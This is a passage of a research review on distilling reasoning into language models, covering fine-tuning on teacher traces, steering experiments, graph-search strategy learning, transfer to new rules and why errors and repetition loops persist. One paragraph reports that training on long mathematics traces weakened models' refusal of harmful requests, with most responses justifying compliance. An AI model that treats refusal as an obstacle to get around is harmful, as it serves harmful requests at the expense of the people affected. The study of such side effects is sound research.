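If student models mainly learn a way of reasoning, the change should be visible in their solutions. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* that, after distillation, models more often look at a problem from several angles and check their own reasoning for mistakes. An earlier version of the study, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), gives the details.

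One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, using one solution per problem. It kept all the solutions without checking their answers, about 85% of which were right. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose from 16.8% to 61.2% and pass@8 from 46.9% to 82.7%. The best of three RL-trained models from the same base reached 50.6% pass@1 and 71.3% pass@8 after training on 17,000 problems.

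The student's solutions, like its teacher's, were full of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which the base model and the RL-trained models hardly used. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to count changes of perspective and cases of self-monitoring, and the student averaged 7.9 and 7.6 respectively per AIME 2024 solution. Models with higher counts also tended to score higher. But the student's solutions averaged 13,975 tokens, twelve times as many as the base model's, so they would contain far more of both behaviours even at the same rate per token.

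Hu and colleagues then prevented the student from writing the characteristic words. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, and both behaviours became about 40% less frequent. On MATH-500 the score fell only from 93.8% to 91.7%. The student sometimes wrote the same doubts in Chinese instead, so it had learned more than a habit of writing "wait".

This experiment is better evidence than the counts, because it changes something and measures the effect. But the banned words included very common ones such as "but" and "me". Forcing a model to avoid those produces unnatural text, which could lower accuracy even if the two behaviours made no difference. Banning equally common words unrelated to doubt or changes of approach would show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from the unnatural text.

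The choice of training problems is a stronger reason to doubt that the student learned only a way of reasoning. All 920 problems came from AIME, the same contest as the test, so the traces may have taught methods that recur in AIME problems. Those methods can't explain all of the improvement, because the student's score on GPQA Diamond's science questions also rose, from 34.9% to 60.0%. Sun and colleagues' result with a student trained only on logic problems and puzzles also supports this conclusion.

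### Copying the style of reasoning from a weaker teacher

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, changed the model that generated the traces while keeping their style. They studied 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model and found that the model commonly restates the problem, explores possible solutions, checks them and then combines the results. It often marks a move between these stages with a phrase such as "Wait" or "What if".

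They described this pattern in a prompt and had GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solve problems in the same style. They made up to five attempts per problem and kept only correct solutions. For comparison, they collected an equal number of traces from DeepSeek-R1, about 18,000, on mathematics, science, logic and code. Another set contained the same questions and answers as the DeepSeek-R1 set but no reasoning. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500, then on AIME 2024.

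| Student | Before | Answers only | GPT-4o traces | DeepSeek-R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4 / 6.7 | 40.6 / 6.7 | 64.2 / 16.7 | 68.4 / 23.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 52.8 / 10.0 | 56.2 / 13.3 | 77.0 / 33.3 | 78.2 / 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8 / 16.7 | 78.8 / 20.0 | 83.4 / 46.7 | 89.0 / 53.3 |

On MATH-500, the two smaller students improved about nine-tenths as much when trained on GPT-4o's traces as when trained on those of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger teacher. The 32B student, which was the strongest, improved only about half as much with GPT-4o's traces as with DeepSeek-R1's.

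GPT-4o scored 16.7% on AIME (5 of 30 problems), while the Qwen student trained on its solutions scored 46.7% (14 problems) with the same prompt. Copying the teacher's ability to solve AIME problems therefore can't explain the student's score. More plausibly, the traces changed how the student used mathematics it already knew, although it also benefited from seeing only GPT-4o's successful solutions.

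Lippmann and Yang also had a smaller model alter the GPT-4o traces to end in wrong answers. The Qwen student still improved to 80.2% on MATH-500, but its AIME score was 26.7% instead of 46.7%.

The study doesn't include a comparison set of GPT-4o solutions in GPT-4o's ordinary style, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from the style and how much from 18,000 correct worked solutions of any kind. Prompting GPT-4o to test results and consider alternatives also changed more than the wording of its solutions, since its own MATH-500 score rose from 75.4% to 81.2%. Lippmann and Yang accept that the traces contain correct reasoning and don't claim that style alone is enough.

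Ye and colleagues partly fill the gap, since their Qwen student got worse at AIME after training on ordinary step-by-step solutions. This suggests worked solutions aren't enough by themselves, but the problems were different too, and the solutions had different authors.

### Steering a base model through the same kinds of step

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared the internals of base and reasoning models to find out whether a base model can already carry out the steps that a reasoning model uses, such as checking an intermediate result, going back to revise an approach or setting a subgoal.

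For each reasoning model, they used its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to sort the sentences of its solutions into a small number of categories. For each category, they then searched for a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to the base model's activations, makes the base model more likely to write the sentences that the reasoning model wrote.

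In the hybrid, the base model solved a problem while the reasoning model processed the same text. A classifier used the reasoning model's activations to decide which kind of step should come next, and the matching vector steered the base model towards that step. The base model's weights did not change. If the hybrid solves nearly as many problems as the reasoning model, the base model could probably already carry out the steps and only needed a signal for when to use them.

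In the 2025 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues concluded from the hybrids' strong performance that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pretraining, and that later training teaches when to use them. The 2026 version, published at ICML under the same title, reaches a different conclusion about distillation. The hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between base models and RL-trained models, but only 11% of the gap for distilled models. A summary of the paper for general readers states that imitating a larger model had taught the distilled models "genuinely new skills".

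Three of the reasoning models share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the fairest comparison. Scores are percent accuracy on MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B student | SFT | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

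Venhoff and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered. For two RL-trained models, the full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random cut this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the steering vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models. The method therefore depends on both the vectors and choosing the right one. But these checks covered only RL-trained models, where the method worked, so they can't show why it failed for distilled ones.

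Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may come from the way they find steering vectors. In the 2025 version, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B from 37.8% to 63.4% on GSM8K, closing more than half of the gap to DeepSeek's distilled Llama. In the 2026 version, with the same models and benchmark, steering lowered the base model's score from 45.6% to 44.0%. If a change of procedure can turn a large gain into a small loss, a low score for the hybrid is weak evidence that the base model lacks the mechanism.

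In the 2025 figures, the hybrid built from Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek's 32B student appeared to close 82% of the gap on GSM8K, but that gap was only 2.2 points, so the gain was 1.8 points.

The distilled models' scores in the 2026 version look high. Venhoff and colleagues report that DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored 93.4% on MATH-500, even though they limited solutions to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek had reported 83.9%. Using DeepSeek's figure would raise the share of the gap closed from 5.7% to about 9%, so the result would not change much.

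A difference in writing style could matter more. Venhoff and colleagues train each steering vector to make the reasoning model's own sentences more probable. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, RL-trained models wrote much like their base model, while the distilled student wrote like DeepSeek-R1. A single vector for a distilled student therefore has to change both the base model's style and its next step, which is harder than changing the next step alone. The method could fail for that reason even if the base model was already able to check a result or revise an approach.

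Venhoff and colleagues describe mechanisms such as verifying and backtracking. Even if distillation adds these mechanisms to a model, they are working habits rather than solution strategies.

Kim and colleagues used SFT to train a base model on solutions from an RL-trained version of the same model. It would be useful to test the steering method on this model. If steering closed most of the gap between it and the base model, the low figures for DeepSeek's students would be due to the text they imitated rather than to SFT itself.

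## Tests with known strategies and with unfamiliar problems

In competition mathematics, someone has to judge which method a solution uses. If a program instead writes the traces by following a known method exactly, another program can check whether the student model follows it too. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* with two standard methods for searching a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links.

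### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Suppose a graph has five nodes. A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to D and E. The task is to find a path from A to E. Breadth-first search and depth-first search both keep a list of nodes they have found but not yet examined. Breadth-first search always examines the node that has been on the list longest, so it examines every node one link from A before any that are farther away. Depth-first search continues from the node it has just found and turns back only at a dead end.

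| Step | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine A, find B and C | Examine A, find B and C |
| 2 | Examine B, find D | Examine B, find D |
| 3 | Examine C, find D again, find E | Examine D, dead end |
| 4 | Examine D, dead end | Examine C, find D again, find E |
| 5 | Examine E, finished | Examine E, finished |

The two searches look the same until the third step. Both reach D twice and must detect the duplicate the second time.

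In Li, Song and colleagues' task, each node is a stock of resources, and each link is a rule that converts some resources into others. The model writes down which stock it is examining, lists every stock it can reach from there, and marks each as new or duplicate. It ends with a plan for reaching the target. A trajectory counts as correct only if every step of the search follows the rules and the plan works.

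They fine-tuned four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same 20,000 problems and about 600 million tokens for each. They measured each model's accuracy on 1,000 new problems. On another 200, they gave each model eight attempts at each problem and counted the problems for which it produced at least one correct search of each kind.

| Training traces | Correct trajectories | Problems solved both ways |
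|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first only | 98.8% | 0 of 200 |
| Depth-first only | 97.7% | 0 of 200 |
| Both, unlabelled | 99.2% | 189 of 200 |
| Both, labelled | 98.5% | 189 of 200 |

The student trained on unlabelled traces of both kinds therefore solved 94.5% of the problems both ways, without losing accuracy. (The labelled student had four attempts with each label.)

The training loss explains why the student doesn't have to choose one method or blend the two. A model that fits the data perfectly predicts each next step according to how likely each method is, given the text so far. If h is that text, the probability of method z is

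P(z | h) = π_z p_z(h) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(h),

where π_z is the share of traces that use z, and p_z(h) is the probability that z would produce h. In the five-node example, with equal numbers of each kind of trace, both methods have a probability of one half after two steps. The model should then examine C half the time and D half the time. Once it has written either one, the other method no longer fits the text, and its probability drops to zero.

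The student behaved much like this. At six points during training, Li, Song and colleagues looked for trajectories that switched from one method to the other before their first mistake. They found none among the 819 to 959 trajectories they could check at each point.

### Mistakes in carrying out a search

Student models that chose a method consistently still made mistakes in following it. Of 24,000 trajectories sampled at different stages of training from models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 5,318 contained a mistake. In 92% of these, the first mistake came where the student had to record a new stock or a duplicate. In only 63 trajectories was the first mistake in choosing what to examine next.

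The students got fewer than three in a thousand of these new-or-duplicate steps wrong. But a trajectory contained about 73 such steps on average, so even that low error rate spoiled about a fifth of all trajectories.

Li, Song and colleagues restarted 767 failed trajectories from just before the mistake to see whether the students could have finished correctly. The students' attempts were fully correct 16.5% of the time without help, and 44.5% of the time when the researchers told them only whether the next stock was new or a duplicate. The final plan worked in about 87% of attempts in both cases, because there was often another route to the target. A test of final answers would therefore have missed most of the faulty searches.

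Li, Song and colleagues also looked for local mistakes in ordinary written reasoning, using two much stronger models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-6 Astra located 3,197 errors in the two models' failed solutions to GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions. The researchers turned each faulty step into a separate question and put it four times to the model that had made the error. In 84% of cases the model answered correctly at least three times, so it could usually do the step that had gone wrong. However, the separate question supplied the facts the step needed, which made it easier than the original task.

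Correcting a single step raised final-answer accuracy by 14.8 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but only 1.6 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models often ran into further difficulties. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the right method, especially on problems it can usually solve.

### Whether the base model could already search

The two students trained on a single method provide most of the control that a decisive test needs. They were trained on the same problems and notation as the mixed student, and on about as much text, but neither solved a problem both ways. The traces determined which searches the students produced.

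The base model may still have known both searches. Both appear in textbooks and a lot of published code, so it had almost certainly read about them in pretraining. Li, Song and colleagues don't report a test of the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, and it would probably have failed one simply because it had never seen the notation. Training on breadth-first traces alone could also have suppressed an existing ability to search depth-first, much as RL stopped a model from working backwards in Zhou and Li's cookie problem.

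The student trained with labels shows that sampling can easily miss a strategy. When the researchers removed the label from the prompt, the student still produced 979 correct trajectories for 1,000 problems. Of these, 960 were breadth-first, 19 fitted both methods and none was clearly depth-first. Anyone who sampled the model only without the label would conclude that it couldn't search depth-first, although it did so reliably when given the depth-first label. A base model could likewise be able to use a strategy that doesn't appear in its samples.

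Earlier work suggests that some models can search without special training. *Autonomous Tree-search Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a fixed instruction was enough to make GPT-4 search breadth-first. Depth-first search worked best when the prompt included examples, and it was less suited to smaller models. In *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* (2024), models fine-tuned only on problems and their answers did well at breadth-first search. Adding the intermediate steps to the training data made those steps more accurate but did not improve the final steps.

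One study of a related method does report the model's score before training. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) used A* search to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write logical proofs. A* always examines the node with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. The model's accuracy on the ProofWriter problem set rose from about 0% to 93.5% in the best of several SFT and RL versions. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, scored 79.6% with examples in its prompt and none of this training.

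A score near zero doesn't establish that the model lacked a strategy. A proof earned credit only if every step was valid, so a model that searched sensibly but made one slip in each proof would also have scored zero. The starting model was also an Instruct model rather than a base model. Checking each step of a base model's attempts separately would give better evidence of whether the strategy was missing.

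### New rules for a familiar task

The graph-search students worked on new problems with the same rules and notation as in training. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules between training and testing. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game in which the player has to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt explained the new values.

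For example, a player with a queen, a 6, a 4 and a 2 can make 24 under the training rule as 10 + 6 + 4 × 2. Under the new rule the answer is 12 + 6 + 4 + 2. A model that still treats the queen as 10 will fail, even if it is good at finding combinations.

In a second task, street navigation, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and an image version. The RL runs started from a model that had already received some SFT. The figures below are the percentage of successes under the new rules, measured per game for cards and per step for navigation.

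| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Chu and colleagues concluded that SFT tends to memorize its training data, while RL learns rules that carry over. Their most striking result is from text navigation, but it is also the hardest to interpret as a failure to learn. Before SFT, the model chose the right relative direction about four times in five. Afterward, it was right about once in 77 steps, far less often than if it had guessed among the few available directions. It was probably still giving compass directions, which can't be right under the new rule. If so, SFT had made the model keep its trained answer format despite the instructions, and the result is little evidence of whether it could still navigate.

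A good test should separate changes in the form of the answer from changes that require a better method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) does this with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The model is trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then has to use numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols for the same four moves. The paper varies the difficulty of the puzzle separately.

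### From invented problems to real questions

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested transfer between less similar problems. They trained small models on problems about invented people and quantities, then tested them on real questions that require facts from several documents. One source of training problems, PhantomWiki, generates articles about 25 fictional people and questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" Another, GSM-Infinity, generates school-style word problems with any chosen number of arithmetic steps.

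RL on PhantomWiki raised Qwen3-0.6B's scores on the real questions by 56% to 131%. None of the facts in the training problems could have helped, so the model must have improved at something more general, such as combining information or presenting answers. Larger models improved less consistently, but memory limits forced the researchers to train them with less suitable settings.

Kabra and colleagues compared RL with SFT only for models trained on GSM-Infinity, whose generator supplies a worked solution to each problem. They tested the models on new GSM-Infinity problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. HotpotQA scores range from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

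| Model | Training | GSM-Infinity (% correct) | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SFT | 77.4 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RL | 64.5 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 13.5 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SFT | 77.4 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RL | 85.3 | 0.67 |

SFT made both models much better at the invented problems but made little difference on HotpotQA. Kabra and colleagues take this to mean that SFT overfits and fails to teach the skill of combining knowledge. The smaller model's HotpotQA score rose slightly after SFT, but that could be due to chance, since the test had 500 questions and each score had a standard error of about 0.02.

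Part of RL's advantage may come from learning the answer format. In a separate run, the researchers rewarded the models only for putting their answers in the right place. This hardly changed the 0.6B model's HotpotQA score but raised the 1.7B model's from 0.59 to 0.64, more than half of its gain from full RL. The 0.6B model's results are therefore better evidence that RL taught more than format.

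The comparison is also weak evidence about distillation. The solutions used for SFT came from a template and had none of the exploring and rechecking found in a reasoning model's traces. Both models had already learned to reason at length, and training them to imitate templated solutions may have weakened that tendency, while RL let them keep reasoning in their own way.

### Training length, data and model strength

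Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) replied to Chu and colleagues in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They argued that what a model learns from SFT can carry over to other subjects if training lasts long enough, uses good traces and starts from a capable model. They fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 correct mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B and tested them on mathematics, science, code and instruction following.

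After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but only slightly better at code and science, and it was worse at following instructions. This reproduced a familiar, disappointing result. With eight passes, most scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Solutions became much longer early in training, then shortened as the scores recovered.

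To separate the effect of repetition from that of the amount of training, Ren and colleagues compared two runs with the same batch size and number of updates. One used 20,000 traces once each, and the other used 2,500 traces eight times. The smaller set scored higher on AIME 2024 (61.7% against 48.0%), GPQA Diamond (59.9% against 46.8%), and LiveCodeBench (51.7% against 45.4%). Dang and colleagues found that repeated passes can reduce pass@k. Both findings can hold, because Ren and colleagues measured average accuracy, which can rise while pass@k falls.

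They also changed the training data but kept the eight passes. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, in percent. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long mathematics traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same traces without the long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
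| Short human solutions to the same problems | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long traces for Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the human solutions, which often skipped steps, lowered every score in the table. A researcher who used only that data would have concluded that SFT harms performance on other subjects. Cutting the long reasoning from Qwen3-32B's traces and keeping only the final summary removed nearly all of the improvement on AIME.

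The Countdown result is the most direct evidence of what the students learned. The traces for Countdown, the number puzzle that Zhou and Li also used, involve trying combinations, giving up on bad ones and checking results, but they contain almost none of the algebra, geometry or number theory that AIME requires. Training on them still nearly tripled the model's AIME score. Ren and colleagues conclude that the procedure in the traces can transfer without the subject matter. Together with the result from Sun and colleagues' student trained on logic puzzles, this is good evidence that long traces teach a way of working, but not that they teach new methods for AIME problems.

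The same training also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests. After training on long mathematics traces, 67.3% of responses to such requests included a justification for complying, such as an educational purpose. The figure was 31.0% after training on the same traces without the reasoning, and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated refusal as another one. If so, the habit spread to situations that were not in the mathematics traces.

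Stronger models gained more. The 14B model improved broadly, the 8B and 4B models improved less, and the 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every test but still wrote very long solutions. Ren and colleagues suggest that weak models copy the length of the traces without learning to use it. But size alone can't explain the 1.7B model's results, because Yu and colleagues greatly improved the same base model at mathematics with traces from a smaller teacher. The choice of traces may matter more for small models.

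Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same 14B base model, using the same problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, which covered mathematics and other subjects. This doesn't show that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO's results depend heavily on its settings.

Ren and colleagues' result does show that the title of Chu and colleagues' paper is too broad. But Chu and colleagues' specific finding still stands, because Ren and colleagues didn't test a model on a familiar task with changed rules. A student could become better at science after studying mathematics and still count a queen as 10 when the rules change, after thousands of games in which that was correct.

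### Correct traces that teach less well

Long, correct traces for the same problems can still produce students of different quality. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) had two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated DeepSeek-R1) and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, solve about 500,000 mathematics problems. They kept only traces with correct final answers and trained four base models on each teacher's traces.

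The students fitted DeepSeek-R1's traces more closely than gpt-oss's. Their training loss per token fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 on DeepSeek-R1's traces, compared with about 0.6 on gpt-oss's. A loss of 0.25 means the student gave the teacher's next token a typical probability of 78%, and a loss of 0.6 means 55%. Yet the students trained on gpt-oss's traces did better on new problems, measured by average accuracy on five mathematics tests, including AIME 2024 and 2025.

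| Student | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

More training didn't close the gap, and neither did allowing longer solutions. Li, Xi and colleagues found that the low loss came largely from routine tokens that are easy to predict, such as the digits in a simple calculation. At words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "perhaps" or "thus", the losses for the two teachers were much closer. DeepSeek-R1's traces contained more routine text between those words, which lowered their average loss.

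A language model then labeled the steps in 100 traces from each teacher. In DeepSeek-R1's traces, 33.3% of the steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% developed the current one. The figures for gpt-oss were 22.5% and 74.6%. DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal directly with another about half the time, compared with a third for gpt-oss. The student models reproduced their teachers' patterns, and those trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces sometimes kept returning to ideas that had already failed.

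Two experiments support this explanation. Deleting a random tenth of the steps from every trace harmed students of gpt-oss more than students of DeepSeek-R1, as expected if more of DeepSeek-R1's steps were dispensable. Removing the DeepSeek-R1 traces that changed direction most often improved the students. When Li, Xi and colleagues kept only the half with the fewest words such as "alternatively", Qwen3-8B's average rose from 57.4% to 59.6%. Keeping the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Length wasn't the problem, since removing the longest fifth of the traces instead lowered the average to 54.5%.

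Frequent changes of direction explain only part of the difference. The best filtering closed about two-fifths of the gap for Qwen3-8B and about a third for Qwen2.5-7B at the same limit on solution length. The Llama result probably has another cause too, because Li, Xi and colleagues' Llama student scored 20.1% on AIME 2024 after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces, while DeepSeek's own distilled version of the same model scored 50.4%.

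These tests all involve mathematics, so "generalization" means solving new problems in the same subject. Both teachers' traces reached correct answers to the same questions, and the researchers didn't compare the mathematical methods in the traces. The weaker students may have seen just as many useful strategies but been worse at following one through.

### What a failure to transfer means

A student model that fails on an unfamiliar task may still have learned a strategy that works on a narrow range of problems. Li, Song and colleagues' student models searched graphs they had never seen, so they can't have memorized the answers. If they failed to search a maze or a family tree, they would still have learned to search depth-first in one notation. The failure would count against the stronger claim that they had learned to recognise when the method applies.

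A model may also fail a test of an ability it still has. Chu and colleagues' navigation model stopped showing an ability it had before SFT, and the student trained with labels stopped searching depth-first when the label was removed. In both cases, whether the model used its ability depended on the form of the task. A different prompt or a few examples of the new rule might bring the ability back, and researchers should try this before concluding that training has erased it.

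Success on a distant task is just as hard to interpret. The Countdown student improved on AIME, but a student could make such gains without learning any new solution strategy, by applying a better way of working through problems to mathematics it learned in pretraining.

A more informative test would keep the method but change the notation, subject and wording. Suppose a student model learns depth-first search from traces about stocks of resources and then uses it in a maze, while a student trained on breadth-first traces doesn't. If the base model also fails to use depth-first search after a clear explanation and several examples, the first student has probably learned a new strategy in a general form from the traces.

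## Why wrong solutions remain after fine-tuning

A student model can learn a new method from its traces and still fail most of the time. Matsutani and colleagues counted clusters of incorrect solutions and found that distilled models still had many, though usually fewer than their base models. One reason is that SFT trains the student on correct solutions and never on its own failures.

### A loss without a penalty for mistakes

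At each position in a trace, fine-tuning trains the model towards a probability of 1 for the trace's token and 0 for every other token. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) analyses how a single update changes a model's predictions. The update pushes each token's score up or down in proportion to the difference between its target probability and its current probability.

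Suppose the student assigns 50% probability to the trace's next token, 30% to a token that starts a mistake and 20% to one that starts another valid method. The update raises the first token's score in proportion to 0.5 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. It doesn't depend on which of those two starts a mistake. Both lose probability only because the total must be one.

Training on a trace also changes the probability of text that isn't in it. When Ren and Sutherland trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, learning from a 4 made it more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. In language models, learning one response slightly raises the probability of similar ones. A wrong solution may have the same setup and similar wording to a trace and differ by only one mistake, so SFT could make it more probable.

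*ORPO* (2024) reports that when a model with 350 million parameters was trained only on the preferred replies in a set of conversations, the rejected replies also became more probable. This is weak evidence about mistakes in mathematics, because rejected replies are often reasonable.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the correct answers to 6,615 school science questions that also had definite wrong answers. On test questions, the correct answers became more probable, but the probability of plausible wrong answers hardly fell, and accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 66.3%. They then trained a second copy of the base model on wrong answers and picked the option with the highest probability under the first copy relative to the second. This raised accuracy to 81.2%. The second copy may have partly learned how question writers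 phrase wrong options, and the method works only for choosing among given answers. Training on wrong answers still improved accuracy far more than training on additional correct ones did.

Penalizing wrong solutions directly can damage the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats SFT as the case in which every example has a reward of +1. It explains that leaving out failures keeps training stable because a log probability can't rise above zero, whereas a penalty can lower it without limit. Ren and Sutherland add that lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves most of the freed probability to the model's most likely output, which may be a repeated phrase.

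Some developers therefore address failures in a later stage. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains a model to reason with a logic solver. After SFT on successful traces, a second stage lowers the probability of failed or poorly supported ones. RL can also make failures less likely, using the model's own attempts. Basic RL weights each attempt by its reward, as *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes, so failures that score 0 have no direct effect. They do have an effect in algorithms such as GRPO, which compare each attempt's reward with the group's average.

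### A new method alongside old errors

Suppose a problem has two valid methods, A and B. The base model almost never completes a solution by method B, and SFT makes both methods equally common.

| | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by method A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Correct by method B | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Wrong | 0.899 | 0.60 |
| Pass@1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Pass@8 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

A set of 256 samples from the base model would contain no solution by method B 77% of the time, so most researchers would conclude that the model lacked the method. After SFT, a set of eight samples contains at least one such solution 83% of the time. The student has gained a method for practical purposes, but 60% of its attempts still fail. The error rate fell from 90% without any penalty on errors, because the two methods' combined share of samples rose by the same amount.

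Pass@1 doesn't have to rise. If SFT had put 5% on each method, the student would still have gained method B, but its pass@1 would have stayed at about 10%.

The student can also make errors when it uses a good method. If it started on A or B every time and needed 100 steps, each 99.1% reliable, it would finish without a mistake only 40% of the time.

### Small errors in long solutions

If each step is right with probability p, a solution of t steps has no errors with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, about 37% of 100-step solutions have no errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship to calculate the length at which the success rate falls to s, which is ln s / ln p. The success rate falls to 50% at 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable, and at 693 steps when each is 99.9% reliable.

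The formula assumes that all steps are equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Sinha and colleagues tested how well these assumptions describe real models. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first total right. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

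Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted mistakes into a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later. Models that reason at length before each answer didn't show this effect.

Repairing mistakes has the opposite effect. If a model catches and fixes half its slips, its reliability per step is effectively 99.5%, and 61% of 100-step solutions end correctly. SFT may give a student little practice at repair, because it trains the student only to continue the trace's text. In later use the student continues its own text, a mismatch that *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out. After a slip, that text may be unlike anything in the student's traces.

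Length alone doesn't make most models fail. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen models on chains of simple rules, such as "if P then Q", with random symbols. Most had perfect or near-perfect accuracy up to 64 steps. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B scored 70% at 128 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 86%. By the simple formula, 70% corresponds to about three errors per thousand steps, which is close to the error rate of Li, Song and colleagues' student models in graph search.

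### Endless repetition

Small student models often fail by repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models fine-tuned on Muennighoff and colleagues' thousand questions. In a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long traces, repetition accounted for over 60% of wrong answers. One solution contained the word "wait" 577 times and the same paragraph 180 times. Repetition was less common in larger models and in those trained on Gemini's shorter traces.

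A model can get stuck repeating a mistake. One problem states that the domain of log(x²) is x < a or x > b, and asks for a + b. Both a and b are zero. DeepSeek's 1.5B student correctly noted that the domain is every real number except zero, but concluded that a must be negative and b positive. It then repeated the paragraph containing this mistake until it reached the length limit.

Stopping the loops saves computation but rarely produces a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the token that ends a solution was among the five most probable next tokens at the end of 87.5% of the repeated blocks. When they raised that token's probability, the average length of the same student's solutions fell from 5,870 to 2,616 tokens, while its accuracy rose only from 80.6% to 81.1%. Most of the extra text therefore came after the model was already stuck or had finished.

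Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trace such loops to the student model's imperfect imitation of its teacher. They had models solve AIME problems, always choosing the most probable next token. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its solutions, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. If the student had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, it would have looped no more often than the teacher.

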